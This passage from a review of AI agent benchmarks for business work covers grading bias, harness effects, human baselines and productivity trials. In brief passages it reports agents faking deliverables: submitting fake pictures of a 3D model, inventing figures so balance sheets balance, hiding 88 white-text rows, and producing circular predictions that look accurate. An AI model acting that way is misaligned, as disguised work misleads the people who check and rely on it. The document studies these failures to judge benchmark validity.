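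In one study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as graders, favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. The prompts were general questions and summaries, and all these models are now old, so the study is better evidence that graders can favour their own answers than of how much they do so in business benchmarks today.

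In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they suggest that it may favour work from its own model family. That is plausible, but strong work is also harder to grade, and lower agreement alone doesn't show whose work the grader favoured.

More recent checks are reassuring. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 together to grade answers on Harvey LAB-AA, and found minimal bias towards models from their own families. On BusinessCaseBench, each of the three judges was related to one of the models it graded, but none changed the ranking, even though the top two models were only 1.2 points apart on the main scores. Detailed rubrics may help, because a judge has less room for favouritism when checking whether an answer includes a particular figure than when choosing the better of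 two reports.

### False claims outside the rubric

BusinessCaseBench's rubrics have no penalty for false statements outside the checklist, so an answer about a takeover could invent a lawsuit against the target company and still get full marks if it met every criterion.

Some judges can't check an agent's claims against its sources. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from long business projects. Its rubric judge is given the agent's work but not the source files the work cites. The judge is told not to fail a criterion just because it can't confirm a source, and to look at whether the citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation could pass if it looked convincing.

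Harvey LAB-AA gives an agent zero for a task if its grading confirms even one serious false claim, however well the agent did on the rubric. In Harvey's studies, made-up content was a main reason legal experts preferred one thorough answer over another. A language model now lists possible false claims in each document, and a second check re-examines each one against the case files. The check covers claims that contradict the files, invented sources and unsupported claims about the case, but not errors about the law itself.

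According to Artificial Analysis, the best result on this check was 0.03 serious false claims per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. A similar check would suit financial and consulting benchmarks, since a client could lose a lot of money by relying on an invented figure.

### The same tasks in a different set-up

In OpenAI's original GDPval tests, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while Claude ran in Anthropic's consumer web app. A gap between two models' scores could therefore come partly from the software they ran in.

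In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis removes this difference by running every model on the 220 public tasks in the same harness, Stirrup. The agent can search the web, read pages, view images (if the model supports them) and run code, and it has 250 turns to submit its files or give up. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' unlabelled work on the same task.

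The results become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, if one model is rated *d* points above another, the share of comparisons it should win, with ties counted as half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. Claude's 9-point lead over Muse means judges should prefer its work about 51% of the time. The margins of error are around 26 points, so the ratings don't show which of the three is best. Judges' favouritism towards their own model family can't easily explain the high rankings of Muse and Kimi, because no judge belongs to either family.

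The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates every other model relative to it. Since the comparisons include no human work, nobody can convert a rating of 1866 into a win-or-tie rate against human work. Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September and version 2.1 has since changed it again.

#### Settings, tools and extra attempts

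Even in the same harness, a model's score can change with its reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1838 at its highest setting, which put it fourth, and 1742 one setting lower, which put it twelfth. That 96-point gap means judges would be expected to prefer the work from the higher setting about 63% of the time, and it is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

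Extra attempts can also raise a score. In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of its work and used a GPT-5 judge to choose the best. A company could do the same, but it would have to pay for all four versions, and the resulting score isn't comparable with another model's score from a single attempt.

Testing models in the same harness makes comparisons fairer, but the harness can still limit their performance. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original APEX-Agents harness did this. It had 79 tools, which the agent had to add and remove itself, and many of them only repackaged Python software that the models could probably already use.

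Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* uses the Stirrup harness instead, and its best score is 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max. The best score on Mercor's own version 1.1 is 82.4%. We can't tell how much of this gap is due to the harness, because the two tests also differ in their tasks, step limits, judges and the models they list.

#### Time and web access

Time limits can make an agent look less capable than it is, but they were probably not the main obstacle on the Remote Labor Index. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had one hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, and little of the relevant software was installed. The benchmark's makers later gave agents much more time and better software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Rerunning an older model under the new conditions would be a better test.

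Web access makes a score depend on the date of the test. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web. Two public tasks already had dead links, which could make them harder, while hindsight makes some other tasks easier. APEX-Agents avoids both problems by giving agents no web access, but it therefore can't test their web research skills.

Minor grading rules can also change scores. Artificial Analysis treats a legal document as missing if its filename differs slightly from the one in the instructions, while Harvey's own version accepts near matches. An excellent contract saved under a slightly wrong name could therefore get zero on Artificial Analysis's version and full marks on Harvey's.

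### Before comparing two scores

A reader should check:

- whether both scores come from the same version of the test and the same tasks
- whether the agent had to succeed once, every time or in the best of several attempts
- whether partial answers earned credit and, if not, how many criteria each answer had to meet
- who graded the work, and whether false claims outside the rubric cost anything
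- whether the harness, tools, time limits, web access and reasoning settings were the same
- whether the difference is larger than the margin of error

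## How far do scores carry over to professional work?

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a test of financial analysis. A bank that buys the agent benefits only if three steps hold:

- **From the test to a real task:** the agent does about as well on the bank's own assignments as on the test.
- **From a task to a job:** the assignments it can do take up enough of an analyst's week to matter.
- **From the agent to the firm:** the bank's staff get more out of the agent than they lose by checking and correcting its work.

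Each step can fail on its own. For example, an agent could produce perfect valuations and still make almost no difference to a team that spends two hours a month on them.

### From the test to a real task

In a February 2026 review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham examined three benchmarks of paid work: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They found three ways in which the tests are simpler than office work.

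In all three tests, the agent gets a single instruction, works alone and hands in a result. A manager who wants a market analysis would usually answer questions, look at a draft and ask for changes. A score could therefore be too high, because an agent that never asks what the client wants isn't penalized when the instructions are complete. It could also be too low, because the agent gets no chance to improve a weak first draft.

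The inputs are also clean, except in APEX-Agents, which includes irrelevant material such as duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this mess is.

Finally, the tasks leave out the wider context of a company. An agent might recommend a discount that the figures in the folder support, even though everyone at the company knows that the board ruled out discounts last year. The makers also removed confidential and personal data, which may have simplified the files.

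Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness for isolated tasks, but they don't expect high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. They expect professionals would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. The forecast is reasonable, but their review compares how the tests are designed and doesn't measure usefulness at work.

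Epoch AI later tested agents on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agents had to gather context and use the right tools, and staff judged the agents by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% on the rubric.

Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved 68.6% of the tasks on APEX-Agents 1.1, so its partial-credit score there must have been at least that high. Epoch's own tasks were therefore probably somewhat harder for it, though perhaps not by much. Epoch is also one small research institute, so its tasks are a poor sample of work across the economy.

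#### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has the most authentic tasks of the three benchmarks. Its 240 projects are jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human graders compare each result with the freelancer's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Most projects involve design, video, audio or architecture, and some involve data analysis, so the index is indirect evidence of how well AI can do business analysts' work.

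When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In February 2026, the best score was 4%, far below the best on GDPval and APEX-Agents. The Decoder reported that by July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

Some of this rise came from a better harness, in which a second agent now acts as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had a limit of $50. That may explain part of its lead. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed every remaining project, it would have scored 14.6%.

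The same update found that LLM judges grading finished work overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half, although they got the ranking roughly right. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and graders could detect this only by opening the model itself.

### Two comparisons with professionals

A score of 60% looks poor until one learns that a professional would score 40%. Few business benchmarks report a human score, and the comparisons with MBA students in a battery simulation and with three economists on EconCausal were only loosely matched. In 2026, two studies tested working professionals and reached opposite results:

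| | Mercor's accounting study | FrontierFinance |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | April 2026 |
| Professionals' experience | about 5.5 years on average | 2 to 5 years |
| Tasks | four month-end accounting scenarios | ten financial models |
| Time per task, professionals | mostly 0.5 to 3 hours | 18.3 hours on average |
| Average score, professionals | about 37% | 77.2% |
| Best AI score | 100% (Claude Opus 5) | 70.9% (GPT-5.4) |

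#### Accountants at month-end

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes the accounting study, in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of APEX-Accounting tasks. In each scenario, they had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

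The human average does not mean that accountants get two thirds of their ordinary work wrong. The task writers originally set out to defeat AI models, so the files contain requirements that are easy to overlook and that build on one another. Missing a single number could lose most of the score. The participants had never worked for the company and had no colleagues to ask. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%.

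Barton puts the cost of each rubric criterion met at $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for Opus 5. The accountants' figure is high partly because they met so few criteria. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost per criterion would have been about $3.80, still 18 times that of Opus 5. These figures exclude the cost of checking the work.

Mercor has an interest in how people read the study, because it makes money by supplying the kind of experts who build benchmark tasks. Barton argues that benchmarks should move on to work that people can't do alone, and says that some new tasks already take teams of experts tens of hours to build. But Barton also says that the results don't make accountants replaceable, because the tasks happened to test what models are best at.

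#### Financial models from scratch

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave agents and professionals much larger tasks. One task was to build a spreadsheet for a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, with a five-year forecast, a debt schedule and the expected returns, and then write a presentation for an investment committee. The professionals outscored GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on eight.

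The human spreadsheets were also easier to use. Graders judged that only one of the ten would need a complete rebuild, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. The agents often typed in values where formulas belonged, and several times they invented a figure to make a balance sheet balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. The professionals' weakness was judgement, and some of their forecasts carried a flat percentage forward without explanation.

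The six-point gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4 may partly reflect differences in grading and working conditions. A finance expert graded the human work, while trained annotators supervised by an analyst graded the AI work. The annotators' scores correlated very closely with the lead expert's, but they could still have been consistently higher or lower. The professionals were also unpaid volunteers who had to work without their usual spreadsheet plug-ins.

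#### Why the results differ

The accounting study used newer models, but that can't be the main reason for the difference. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 69% on the accounting tasks, far above the accountants, while the newer GPT-5.4 lost to the professionals on FrontierFinance.

Seniority doesn't explain the difference either, since the accountants had more years of experience than most of the finance professionals. However, the two groups do different work, and years of experience are a crude measure of skill.

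The tasks and the marking probably matter most. An agent can score well on the accounting tasks by reading every file and consistently following detailed instructions. Building a financial model also requires choosing sensible forecasts and producing something other people can check and update. The FrontierFinance professionals, like the agents, saw the rubric before they started, so they knew which details would earn marks.

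The GDPval time formula suggests that GPT-5.4 could still save time on these tasks. The agent took about an hour per task, and grading a spreadsheet took a person a little over 2.5 hours, which gives a rough idea of how long checking would take. If a bank checked every draft and rebuilt two out of ten, the average time would be

2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3 = 6.2 hours.

The saving would disappear only if repairing each of the other eight drafts took more than 15 hours. Even drafts that aren't ready to send, like those on BankerToolBench, could therefore be a useful start.

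As with GDPval, this works only if the checker catches the errors. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a test of scientific reproducibility, warns that people may take longer to fix an agent's failures than a colleague's. The spreadsheet with 88 invisible rows is probably an example of such a failure.

### From a task to a job

Benchmarks cover few of the tasks that make up people's jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks with the US government's job descriptions and found that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Business and finance has better coverage than most fields, with 33 of its 48 occupations covered, but an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks has at least five test questions.

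The uncovered tasks limit how much a better agent can help a worker. If an analyst spends 40% of the week gathering data, an agent that does this ten times as fast cuts the analyst's total working time by 36%, and one that is a hundred times as fast cuts it by 39.6%. After the first improvement, even a large gain on a data-gathering benchmark saves the analyst little more time.

According to Barton, the Mercor study left out client communication, asking the right questions and building up knowledge of the company, all of which are part of an accountant's job. These tasks may become a larger share of the job as agents take over the structured work. If so, existing benchmarks would cover less and less of what people are still paid to do.

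Some evidence suggests that AI's progress isn't confined to the tasks benchmark makers chose. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from the government's job descriptions. They found that AI improved broadly and continuously instead of jumping ahead in a few narrow areas. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't cover the meetings and negotiations around those tasks.

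Working with other people is harder to test, and general ability seems to predict it only partly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared 17 models' scores as teammates with their scores on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.92, which suggests that the index separates strong models from weak ones well, but it was less useful for comparing models of similar ability. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were within a point of each other on the index, but Gemini scored 11 points higher as a teammate. The teamwork score is also a benchmark result, so it may not match how colleagues would rate these models after working with them for a month.

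### When professionals work with AI

The best-known trial of AI in professional work took place at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

On 18 tasks that suited the AI, such as developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers had also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong:

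| | Correct | Rated coherence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with an introduction to prompts | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The consultants who had the introduction were the fastest, the most convincing and the least accurate. The researchers picked this problem on purpose, so the trial doesn't show how often such problems come up in ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the details are now mainly of historical interest.

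Later trials also found gains. Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave some employees at the National Bank of Slovakia access to generative AI. Quality and efficiency improved greatly for most of them, and the benefit was greatest on non-routine work. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants did better than a control group but worse than data scientists, and they were no better at answering technical questions once they lost access.

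#### Do better models help people more?

None of those trials shows whether a model with a higher benchmark score makes people more productive. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, comes closest. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks averaging about 26 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others each got one of 13 models. Merali compared the models by release date and by the computing power used to train them, not by benchmark scores.

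Access to any model raised base pay per minute, which mostly reflects speed, by 81%. Average grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about another 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. This estimate may be too high because the analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the 8% could reflect the benefit of having AI at all.

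The results for quality are more surprising. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.5 on average. Merali also had graders mark answers that the models had written alone:

| | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person with the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

Participants improved the weaker models' answers but apparently made the strongest models' answers worse. They also lost money by doing so, since any grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Merali concludes that people pull good answers back towards their own level. The participants may instead have received worse drafts because they gave the models less complete instructions than Merali did.

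If this result holds more widely, the benchmark score of a model working alone would predict its users' speed better than the quality of their work. But the participants came mainly from an online research platform and used a text-only chatbot. Gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, where a modern agent should help more than a chatbot. The study is therefore weak evidence about agents that return a finished spreadsheet.

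#### Handing work to an agent

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, which a large company had used in hiring, was to build a program that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

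By default, the agent used circular reasoning. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as likely to leave, then use the number of meetings to predict who had that label. The resulting accuracy was over 90% but meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem down and questioned the agent's assumptions.

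Ma and colleagues did not randomly assign people to delegate, and they allowed only 30 minutes for a task that people normally have several days to do. Their study still shows that checking an agent's work can fail because the people who would gain most from its expertise are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

According to VentureBeat, the freelance marketplace Upwork has reported completion rates up to 70% higher when experts worked with agents on more than 300 real projects. The 70% figure is the best case, and Upwork earns money when clients hire experts.

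#### A benchmark gap in real use

Programming offers a rare direct test of whether a higher score leads to more finished work. In June 2026, US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to it.

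Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Users also proposed about as many changes per day during the suspension as before it.

The 10.8 points may still have mattered. More than 90% of the changes were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined, 95% of the merged changes had been accepted by the person who submitted them. Developers might also have used the better model for harder work, which a count of changes wouldn't show. The study is good evidence that a higher score doesn't automatically produce more accepted work, but a bank would need a stricter measure of its analysts' output.

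### What surveys of firms can show

In December 2025, 17% of US businesses in a Census Bureau survey said they used AI, compared with 88% in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* explains that McKinsey asked mostly large firms and counted those using AI in at least one business function. In the Census survey, about 30% of businesses with more than 250 employees used AI. By December 2026, the overall Census figure had risen to a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

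Profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Benchmark scores can still reflect real ability when profits don't change, as an invented example shows.

An agent can perform as well at work as it did on a benchmark without raising a company's profit. For example, a company might have revenue of $100M and costs of $90M, including $5M for its analysts. An agent that saves the analysts 20% of their time frees up work worth $1M. If the company keeps all its analysts and they do more thorough work, its costs stay the same and this year's profit doesn't rise. If it employs fewer analysts, profit could rise from $10M to almost $11M, unless competitors with the same agent cut their prices.

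Good company results wouldn't prove that a benchmark is valid either. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs research on a few US industries that use AI heavily, where output per worker is rising fast while employment falls. AI may well be part of the reason, but such figures can't show which model or task was responsible, and companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

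Gains also depend on how a company organises its work. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 organisations. Those who actively used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but the trial found no wider change in how people divided up their work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often came from reorganising roles around AI. Anthropic sells Claude, and the sample did not include companies that had stopped using it.

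A Harvard Business School trial could help separate the effect of an agent from the effect of how a company introduces it. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered for February 2026, compares agents that workers build with local knowledge, an agent the company develops centrally, and a standard AI assistant. Its results don't appear to be public yet.
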